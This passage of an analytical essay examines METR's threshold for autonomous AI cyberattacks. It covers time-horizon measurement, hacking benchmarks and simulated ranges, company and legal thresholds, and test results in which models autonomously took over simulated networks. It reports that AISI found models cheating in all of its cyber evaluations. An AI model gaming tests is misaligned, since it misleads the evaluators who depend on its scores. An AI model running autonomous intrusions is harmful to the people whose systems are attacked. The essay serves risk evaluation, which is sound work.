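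Murray and colleagues modelled uplift, not autonomous attacks, so the study is only indirect evidence about METR's claim. But a group with autonomous agents would still need a reputation and risk arrest.

### How well the numbers have aged

When the researchers made their estimates in October 2025, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Those scores are well out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute measures progress by how long the hacking tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes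 the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

If the length of the tasks that models can manage doubled every 4.7 months, it would be about eight times as great in December 2026 as in October 2025. Murray and colleagues' last column, which they meant to represent the future, may now be closer to the present than the middle column. Its figures may even be too low, because a model that can complete long attacks has abilities that neither benchmark was designed to test.

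A more basic problem is that the researchers kept defences fixed. They expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is reasonable for about a year but much less so for a decade. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if they were losing too much money. The researchers agreed, and said the biggest drawback of their models for now was probably that they were static. They also hadn't yet checked their results against real incidents.

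*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses incident data and the results of simulated attacks on networks to apply the same method to hacking. It recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, which would make them depend on forecasts as uncertain as those in the table.

### Official warnings

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in "months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They urged organisations to expose fewer systems to attack and to install security updates faster.

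In November, the NCSC's Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, and the agency thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Horne said AI could find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale, but had not invented new kinds of attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency similarly judged that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them operate at larger scale.

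In its latest warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), dated 1 December, the NCSC tells all organisations that the progress of frontier models has changed their risk. The warning followed a laboratory result in which two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wanted organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

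These agencies may have secret evidence, so their warnings deserve some weight. But the warnings are forecasts, and an agency will face much more criticism for failing to warn of a disaster than for warning too early. In both September and November, experts had not yet observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in repairs.

### The short term and the long term

The NCSC's Chismon thinks that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, while the NCSC's annual review predicts that defenders will keep the advantage. Both can be right if they apply to different periods.

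In the short term, the main danger is the backlog of old flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that after a flaw is found, the developer has to write a fix and then every user has to install it. Once the fix is public, attackers know about the flaw and can use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

The number of published flaws an organisation has yet to repair is roughly the rate at which they appear multiplied by the time each repair takes. If ten relevant flaws appear each month and repairs take two months, about 20 are open at any time. If AI increases the rate sixfold and repairs still take two months, about 120 are open. The organisation would have to cut its repair time to ten days to return to 20. If repairs took half a day, only about one would be open, which helps explain the NCSC's advice.

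The evidence suggests that many organisations are much slower than that. According to the NCSC, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix. The number of critical flaws published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 in the weeks after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

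Evidence on whether software is running out of flaws would be more useful for judging the long term. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, discoveries should eventually decline, and attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the rate of repairs will stay high or fall again. A few months of data can't settle it, because one would expect a sixfold increase in fixes at the start of either outcome.

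The long-term balance also depends on whether defenders can safely automate their responses, a problem Chismon considers unsolved. Britain is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks, and £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the economy. Funding may remain a problem for other defenders. A company that finds a flaw in widely shared software pays for the whole search but gets only a small part of the benefit, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect companies to search too little unless governments coordinate the work.

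METR's claim is about "existing" defences, so it is mainly about the short term, where the case for it is strongest. The threshold has no such time limit, because it measures what a model can do, not how well defenders are prepared.

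## How can a tester tell that a model has reached the threshold?

In its later wordings, METR reduced the threshold to the length of the hacking challenges that a model solves half the time, which a laboratory can measure. Testers call this length the model's time horizon. They count it in hours of human work, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour challenge in a fraction of that time.

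### From test scores to a time horizon

METR devised the method mainly for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and the tester takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (This kind of average gives less weight to one very slow person.) If nobody has a reliable time for a task, an expert estimates one.
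2. The model attempts each task several times, and the tester records each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The tester fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve, which METR (2026) gives in a discussion of its modelling choices, is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

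Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) gives the curve its S shape. The tester chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each length, with these invented results:

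| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 16 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 7 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 20% |

The best fit has h close to 4 hours and β close to 1. The model fails METR's eight-hour test because its chance of success at eight hours is about a third. At 40 hours the curve gives 9%, so it also fails the test for tier 2. If a developer required 80% reliability, the model's horizon would be one hour.

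A model that scores 50% may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method also depends on what counts as one task. METR excludes work that many people could easily share, such as a thousand one-hour problems or a search for a few items in a huge amount of material. Looking for a flaw in millions of lines of code can be that kind of search. If a tester labelled such a search a 40-hour challenge, a model could pass the tier 2 test without any of the planning that tier 2 is meant to test.

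### Measurements of hacking ability

For its eight-hour test, METR cites *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), a study by the research group Palisade. Palisade opened two hacking competitions to AI agents in March 2025. In the larger one, 8,129 human teams registered, and the best agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, which put it in the top 10%. Petrov and Volkov calculated that AI could solve challenges that took the median participant about an hour.

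METR's test refers to the median expert, but anyone could enter the competition, and participants ranged from casual players to professionals. The organisers also timed participants from first opening a challenge to submitting the answer, which presumably includes breaks. Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation using only the better teams and got horizons of a similar order of magnitude, but these could still differ severalfold.

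Peters (2025) got a far lower figure, estimating in June 2025 from five sets of hacking tasks that the best models had a horizon of six minutes. He gave the models a single attempt at each task. For many tasks he also relied on the time the first team took to solve them, which he later called a possibly significant reason for the low result. If the fastest team solves a challenge in six minutes and a typical expert needs an hour, a tester can credit a model that solves it with either time.

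His work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which ran a larger study in 2026 with ten security professionals and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours.

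The newest figures specifically on hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers models up to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026. AISI prefers to measure horizons at an 80% success rate, and at that rate Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. AISI's six longest tasks take experts eight to twelve hours. Mythos Preview later solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

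The results differ partly because the testers gave the models different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

| Study | Models from | Human times | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Early 2025 | Median participant in a competition | About 1 hour |
| Peters | Mid-2025 | Often the fastest team | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus, 2 million tokens | Early 2026 | Study with ten professionals | About 3 hours |
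| Lyptus, 10 million tokens (GPT-5.3 Codex) | Early 2026 | Study with ten professionals | 10.5 hours |
| AISI, 2.5 million tokens | Spring 2026 | Timed experts and estimates | Too long to measure reliably |

At Lyptus's rate, a three-hour horizon would take about eight months to grow to eight hours. AISI's results suggest that models reached eight hours within a few months on a similar budget, although the two sets of tasks differ. METR's two tests, at eight and 40 hours, are only 2.3 doublings apart. That is about thirteen months at Lyptus's rate, or eleven at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February 2026.

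### Low scores from weak testing

A model can fail a test that it would pass if the tester used it better. Petrov and Volkov give two examples from earlier research. Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software flaw, and a Google team raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another set of challenges, GPT-4o's score rose from at most 40% to 92% after other researchers spent five weeks improving how they used it.

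Palisade had the same trouble. One of its agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first competition but only 5 of 62 in the second. About two thirds of the second set required interacting with other machines, which the agent's software could not do properly. The winning agent, whose developers had spent about 500 hours designing it, solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's. A company that had tested only with Palisade's agent would have badly underestimated what AI could do at the time.

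This is why METR's test specifies an "elicited" model, and why Palisade suggests paying outsiders to compete for the highest score. The prize pool for its first competition was only $7,500. But a developer can never be sure that nobody will get a higher score later. A pass shows that the model can solve the challenges, but a model that could solve them may still fail if the tester doesn't elicit its full ability.

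Whether a model reaches METR's threshold can depend on its token budget. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours and would fail the eight-hour test, but it would pass with ten million. AISI keeps its limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks more would probably still help.

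METR doesn't specify a budget, but its cost condition suggests one. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, so each attempt can cost up to half of what an expert would charge. At $60 an hour, the rate that Lin and colleagues used for a penetration tester, an expert would charge $480 for an eight-hour challenge, so the tester could spend up to $240 on each attempt. A score of 50% within that budget would be evidence about both ability and cost. Without a set budget, a company could make its model fail the test by spending too little on each attempt.

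### Running out of hard tasks

A test can also be too easy to measure the best models. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks in its general test suite that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR described the result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

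In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit for the model's horizon. Drawing on other evidence as well, it concluded that the model was roughly on trend. These results come mostly from software engineering and machine learning, so they don't directly give a horizon for hacking. But AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks, where the best models succeed so often without a token limit that it can't calculate a horizon.

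This has little effect on the eight-hour test, since a model that solves nearly every eight-hour challenge has clearly passed. It matters much more for the 40-hour test, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours and, in March 2026, METR had none over 30. A tester using either set would have to extrapolate well past the data, and the resulting estimate can be too uncertain to show whether a model has passed. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 hours, far below the 40 required, to 55 hours, which is above it.

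Harder tasks are expensive to make, partly because human experts have to do them to show how long they take. If three experts each spent 40 hours on one challenge, at $60 an hour, timing it would cost $7,200. Timing thirty such challenges would cost over $200,000, and some of the experts would fail, so their attempts would not give a usable completion time.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which concerns the automation of AI research rather than hacking. In one task relevant to the shortage of tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Testers apparently can't yet leave this work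 to the models they are testing.

### How long is eight hours?

The human times are only rough. METR calculates that 80% of individual experts' times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When a researcher estimates the length of a task that nobody has completed, the factor is four, so a task labelled as eight hours long could easily take two. AISI timed people on only a little over a third of its hacking tasks.

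Several seemingly technical choices can move a model across METR's line. On METR's general suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, this fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured eight hours could then be anything from three and a half to eighteen. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%. But according to METR's own analysis, the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably the ones whose length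 people overestimated. Correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be zero.

The estimated rate of progress is much more reliable than the horizon itself. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model released before Mythos Preview. But METR's threshold depends on the horizon, not its growth rate. A developer who takes the factor of 2.3 seriously should start preparing when the measured horizon reaches about three and a half hours. With a doubling time of five months, that would be about six months before it reaches eight hours.

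### What a pass leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would leave out stealth, scale and damage, because a typical challenge only requires the solver to find a string of text hidden in a single, deliberately flawed system.

A 50% success rate on individual tasks can also mean a much lower success rate over a long operation. An attack of ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance and no second attempts, will succeed about once in a thousand times. An attacker who can retry freely will do much better, but an intruder who has to stay hidden often can't retry. Stealth probably requires reliability closer to 99%, which is very hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring it would take around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost none of them faulty.

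Results for GPT-5.3 Codex suggest that a model can pass METR's eight-hour test without being able to carry out a whole attack, as the definition requires. The model's horizon of 10.5 hours in Lyptus's study would pass the test. But Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that it completed none of the scenarios in a benchmark of longer operations, despite strong results on single tasks. Its performance fell when it had to coordinate many steps or make decisions under time pressure. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different tasks and set-ups.

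Lukošiūtė argues in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that most evaluations measure only what a model can do, while risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt it and how much harm they could then cause. In her case study, models used as hacking assistants complied with most requests and answered with moderate accuracy, but she rated the risk as only moderate because the help gave attackers little practical advantage. She recommends studying how attackers behave and including economic measures in the tests. RAND adds that tests of attacking skill alone leave out what the same models do for defenders.

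The criticism is right about what the scores mean, but developers still need something they can measure before release. An eight-hour pass is best treated as a warning that a model might be able to carry out damaging attacks. This justifies a closer look and perhaps some safeguards that are easy to add, but it is weaker evidence that the model has reached the threshold as METR defines it.

For a closer look, testers usually use a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. A range can show whether a model can link the stages of an attack, whereas even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built its first range for this reason. It simulates a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. But AISI's early ranges were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network.

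AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two models took over the institute's hardest range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. This answers the objection that test systems contain a way in because somebody put it there. But no defenders were actively trying to stop the models, so the result is little evidence of how stealthy a model is or how it adapts when somebody notices it.

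AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Testers could then measure how often defenders catch a model, as well as how often it succeeds and what each success costs. These measurements would cover most of METR's definition, but not damage, which depends on the real organisation under attack.

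## How do companies and laws draw the line?

No large developer uses METR's combination of autonomy, sophistication and cost. OpenAI and Google leave cost out of their cyber thresholds, Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, and Meta mentions cost but accepts speed as an alternative. Legislators in California and New York start from the size of the harm. A model can therefore be well past one threshold while still far below another.

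### OpenAI's High and Critical

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (those made fairly difficult to attack) or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

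A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days in many hardened critical systems in real use, and develop working exploits for them at all levels of severity.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from beginning to end.

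The second condition resembles METR's April 2025 wording without the cost limit. The first is quite different, because a model can meet it without running an attack. It covers the earlier example of a model that finds flaws for five criminals, which METR's definition does not. OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, and its published evidence for that decision was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws.

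*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from the time of the framework's release, calls the High threshold vague and objects that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automates anything. That objection depends partly on how one reads the threshold. OpenAI writes that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating, so other ways might count, but it names none. The commentary also calls the Critical threshold "extremely high", but OpenAI had a model above that threshold within seventeen months.

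OpenAI wrote a second set of tiers, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Tier 3 has the same two conditions as Critical. Tier 2 is close to High but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond public sources, or that give material technical help with known methods.

Under the legal framework, a risk is severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Halstead and Righetti put the damage figure in OpenAI's own framework at $100 billion. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. But the top cyber tier is the same in both, so OpenAI probably didn't derive it from either dollar figure.

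### Google's single level

Google's only cyber threshold is the uplift level, which a model reaches if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets such levels by working backwards from severe harm to the minimum abilities a model would need. The cyber definition doesn't list those abilities, so an outsider can't tell whether finding a zero-day is enough to reach the level.

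In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the "tracked capability level", for risks that are significant but not yet severe. It set these levels for weapons, such as biological and chemical weapons, and for AI research and misalignment, but not for hacking. A model that made ordinary extortion much easier without adding to high-impact attacks would therefore not cross any of Google's cyber thresholds.

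### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research.

The omission is recent. The Frontier Model Forum's list for January 2026 includes an Anthropic threshold for models that significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Its examples included new chains of zero-day exploits and large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum published its list. The most likely reason for the omission is how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe under the policy. The policy's examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a worm that did $10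 billion of damage would fall far short of those.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to comply with California's law, does cover hacking, using what Anthropic describes as a system of capability tiers. The factors that Jackson and colleagues found in those tiers, such as novelty and automation, are closer to METR's ideas of sophistication and autonomy than anything in Google's definition is. Anthropic therefore deals with cyberattacks in the document the law requires, but not in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls its voluntary statement of best practice.

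Anthropic's voluntary policy does use cost in its threshold for a different danger, automated research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A similar factor would have made clear what METR meant by "comparable".

### Meta's outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to its Frontier AI Framework, starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Three of them involve hacking or fraud, and each must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss:

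- Cyber 1: AI makes a damaging attack substantially easier or cheaper, against a target with the security typical of its kind.
- Cyber 2: AI automatically finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular software, where human expert teams would need a month or more on average to find them.
- Cyber 3: AI greatly expands fraud, extortion and scams.

In each case the AI must achieve this for "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without frontier AI. Meta's cost condition is therefore stricter than METR's in that matching the cost of human experts isn't enough, but looser in that a model that costs more can still qualify by being much faster. This covers an attacker who would pay double to strike before somebody fixes a flaw.

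A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of these scenarios. Meta's previous framework required that a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which is much harder to show because an attacker can nearly always use something else. Meta also used to describe the target in Cyber 1 as protected by best practice, for example fully patched. The target now has typical security, which is easier to defeat. Both changes make the threshold easier to reach.

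Meta is unusually specific about testing. It starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and tests it on realistic challenges. A model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt would score about 75%, because its chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.87^10. METR's test requires 50% reliability, though on much longer tasks.

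Meta's Cyber 1 rating becomes final if the model completes one attack on a realistic company network within ten attempts without setting off standard alarms. METR's test, by contrast, doesn't measure stealth. Cyber 2 requires the model to produce working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta doesn't put a number on "significant financial loss", so the harm part of its threshold is as vague as Google's.

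### Why the wording stays vague

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, which draws on discussions among its member companies, explains much of this vagueness. The same skills serve attackers and defenders, and security keeps changing as people discover new flaws and fix old ones. Several companies refer to "hardened" or "state of the art" targets, but there is little agreement on what counts as good security. A target considered hardened this year may not be next year, so the meaning of a threshold can change even if its wording stays the same.

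The Forum compares four kinds of threshold. The amount of computation used in training is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk estimates address the danger directly but are too uncertain to apply reliably. Lists of harmful outcomes connect a model to real damage, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and test. Most companies, as well as METR, have settled on capabilities as a compromise.

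Nearly every company in the Forum treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, but they differ on whom a model must help to reach the threshold. In January 2026 Amazon's threshold concerned help to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's highest level included help to well-resourced experts who attack hardened targets, a group that most frameworks don't cover.

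Two of the Forum's open questions matter a good deal for METR's argument. The first is whether to count help to many novices whose small harms add up, or only help that lets one attacker do enormous harm. METR's worry about overwhelmed defences is largely about the many novices. The second is how much evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed a line. The Forum thinks a single test will rarely settle this and recommends several kinds of evidence, but nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

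### Lines drawn by harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack on that scale counts if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The only other incidents that count are those involving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes that a model commits without oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

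California's law, like METR's threshold, is about autonomous attacks. If a criminal used a model to write a worm and then released it personally, the attack might cause $5 billion of damage without meeting the cyberattack part of the law's definition.

The words "single incident" also exclude damage spread across many separate attacks. Suppose a model ran a thousand extortion attacks, each doing $2 million of damage. The total would be $2 billion, but no attack would come near the limit. Unless a court treated the whole series as one incident, the definition would not cover the flood of attacks that METR fears. Espionage also fits badly under this or any other limit set in dollars.

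SB 53 defines the harm but doesn't specify what a model must be able to do before it poses such a risk. As METR quotes it, the law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This is somewhat circular, since company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

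New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a slightly different limit of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. A crime committed by a model counted only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

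The Beijing statement is older and has no legal force. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This rules out the ability itself, whereas the companies' thresholds mostly determine which safeguards a model needs. The scientists didn't specify how large a loss counts as serious.

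The table compares these lines with METR's. It leaves out Anthropic's voluntary policy, which has no cyber line, and the company's compliance framework, whose tiers combine several factors.

| | Requires autonomy? | Names a level of sophistication? | Mentions cost? | Names a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, April 2025 | Yes | Typical of states | Human experts' cost or lower | No |
| METR, November 2025, tier 1 | Yes | Only in its test: eight-hour challenges | Human experts' cost or lower | "Damaging", no amount |
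| OpenAI, High | Both named routes involve automation | Reasonably hardened targets, or useful flaws | No | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | Zero-days in hardened systems, or new strategies | No | No |
| Google, cyber uplift | No | High-impact attacks | No | "Severe", no amount |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | No | Targets with typical security | Much lower cost or less time | Large-scale casualties or significant loss |
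| Meta, Cyber 2 | Yes | A month's work for an expert team | Much lower cost or less time | Large-scale casualties or significant loss |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for cyberattacks | No | No | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| Beijing statement | Yes | No | No | Serious financial loss or equivalent |

### One model against every line

Suppose a model can find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems, some of them running popular software, and write working exploits without help. For each flaw, an expert team takes a month and charges $40,000, while the model takes a day and costs $400,000. At first the model can't carry out any other part of an attack. Its developer then improves it until it can run whole campaigns at the level of a leading state, still at ten times what experts would charge.

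| | Finds and exploits flaws only | Also runs whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| METR, April 2025 | No | No, because of cost |
| METR, tier 1 definition | No | No, because of cost |
| METR, tier 1 test | Probably | Probably |
| METR, tier 2 definition | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | Yes |
| Google, cyber uplift | A matter of judgement | Probably |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Probably, because it is faster | Probably |
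| Anthropic's voluntary policy | No cyber line | No cyber line |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | Yes, if the damage could be large enough |
| Beijing statement | No | Yes, if the losses could be serious |

The first version already crosses OpenAI's highest threshold but falls far short of METR's. Google would have to estimate how many attackers could pay $400,000 for a flaw and what they would do with it. The model would probably not meet the cyberattack part of California's definition, because people would still be running the attacks.

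Under METR's template, the second version meets the definition of tier 2, the more dangerous tier, but not the definition of tier 1, because only tier 1 has a cost condition. METR presumably didn't intend this. A developer could avoid the problem by treating any model in tier 2 as also meeting the definition of tier 1.

### What leaving cost out changes

The second version also shows the best reason to leave cost out of the definition. METR's April definition would not cover it, even though some governments would pay ten times an expert's fee. OpenAI's would, and it also avoids the question of whose wages to use. OpenAI's testers can spend as much as they like on bringing out a model's abilities, whereas under a cost condition a developer can always argue that an expensive success doesn't count.

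OpenAI's definition would rate a model Critical whether each flaw cost $400,000 or $4,000, so it can't distinguish a rare danger from a common one. A criminal group with $1 million could buy two flaws at the higher price and 250 at the lower one, when far smaller groups could also buy their first. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured for other tasks, the drop would take less than two years.

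A line that ignores cost can also come too early. If only a few states can afford an attack, and they already have people who can do it, safeguards that slow down thousands of legitimate users may prevent very little. In this example, however, the line would come only about eleven months before the model's price matches the experts', again assuming the model's price falls 13-fold each year.

Anthropic's factor of five would be a reasonable compromise. If METR counted any model within five times an expert's cost as comparable, the second version would cross the April line after about three months instead of eleven. Developers would have roughly eight more months to prepare, and the threshold would still exclude attacks that hardly anyone could afford.

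## Have AI models reached the threshold in tests?

The expensive model in that example was invented, but real models can now do much of what it did at low cost. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated company network by themselves, typically for a few hundred dollars. This settles whether models have reached the threshold under some of METR's wordings, but not under the April 2025 wording, largely because no security staff were defending the network.

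### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the first range that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built, involves a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

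Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. In May, Help Net Security reported 6 successes in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The two models also had similar success rates on AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved about half.

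The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The range didn't penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Models can also get high scores by cheating, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded before they count the success.

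### An industrial control system

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to pass through first. Help Net Security reported that the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

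This result is more relevant than the others to METR's scenarios of physical damage, but it still falls far short of them. Van der Merwe thought a catastrophic attack on a power grid would require coordinated action against dozens to hundreds of targets, while Cooling Tower is a single simulated site without defenders. A simulation also can't show how quickly real operators would restart the machinery by hand.

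### Zero Energy

AISI planted a weak route in The Last Ones but not in the newest range, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy models the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

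AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

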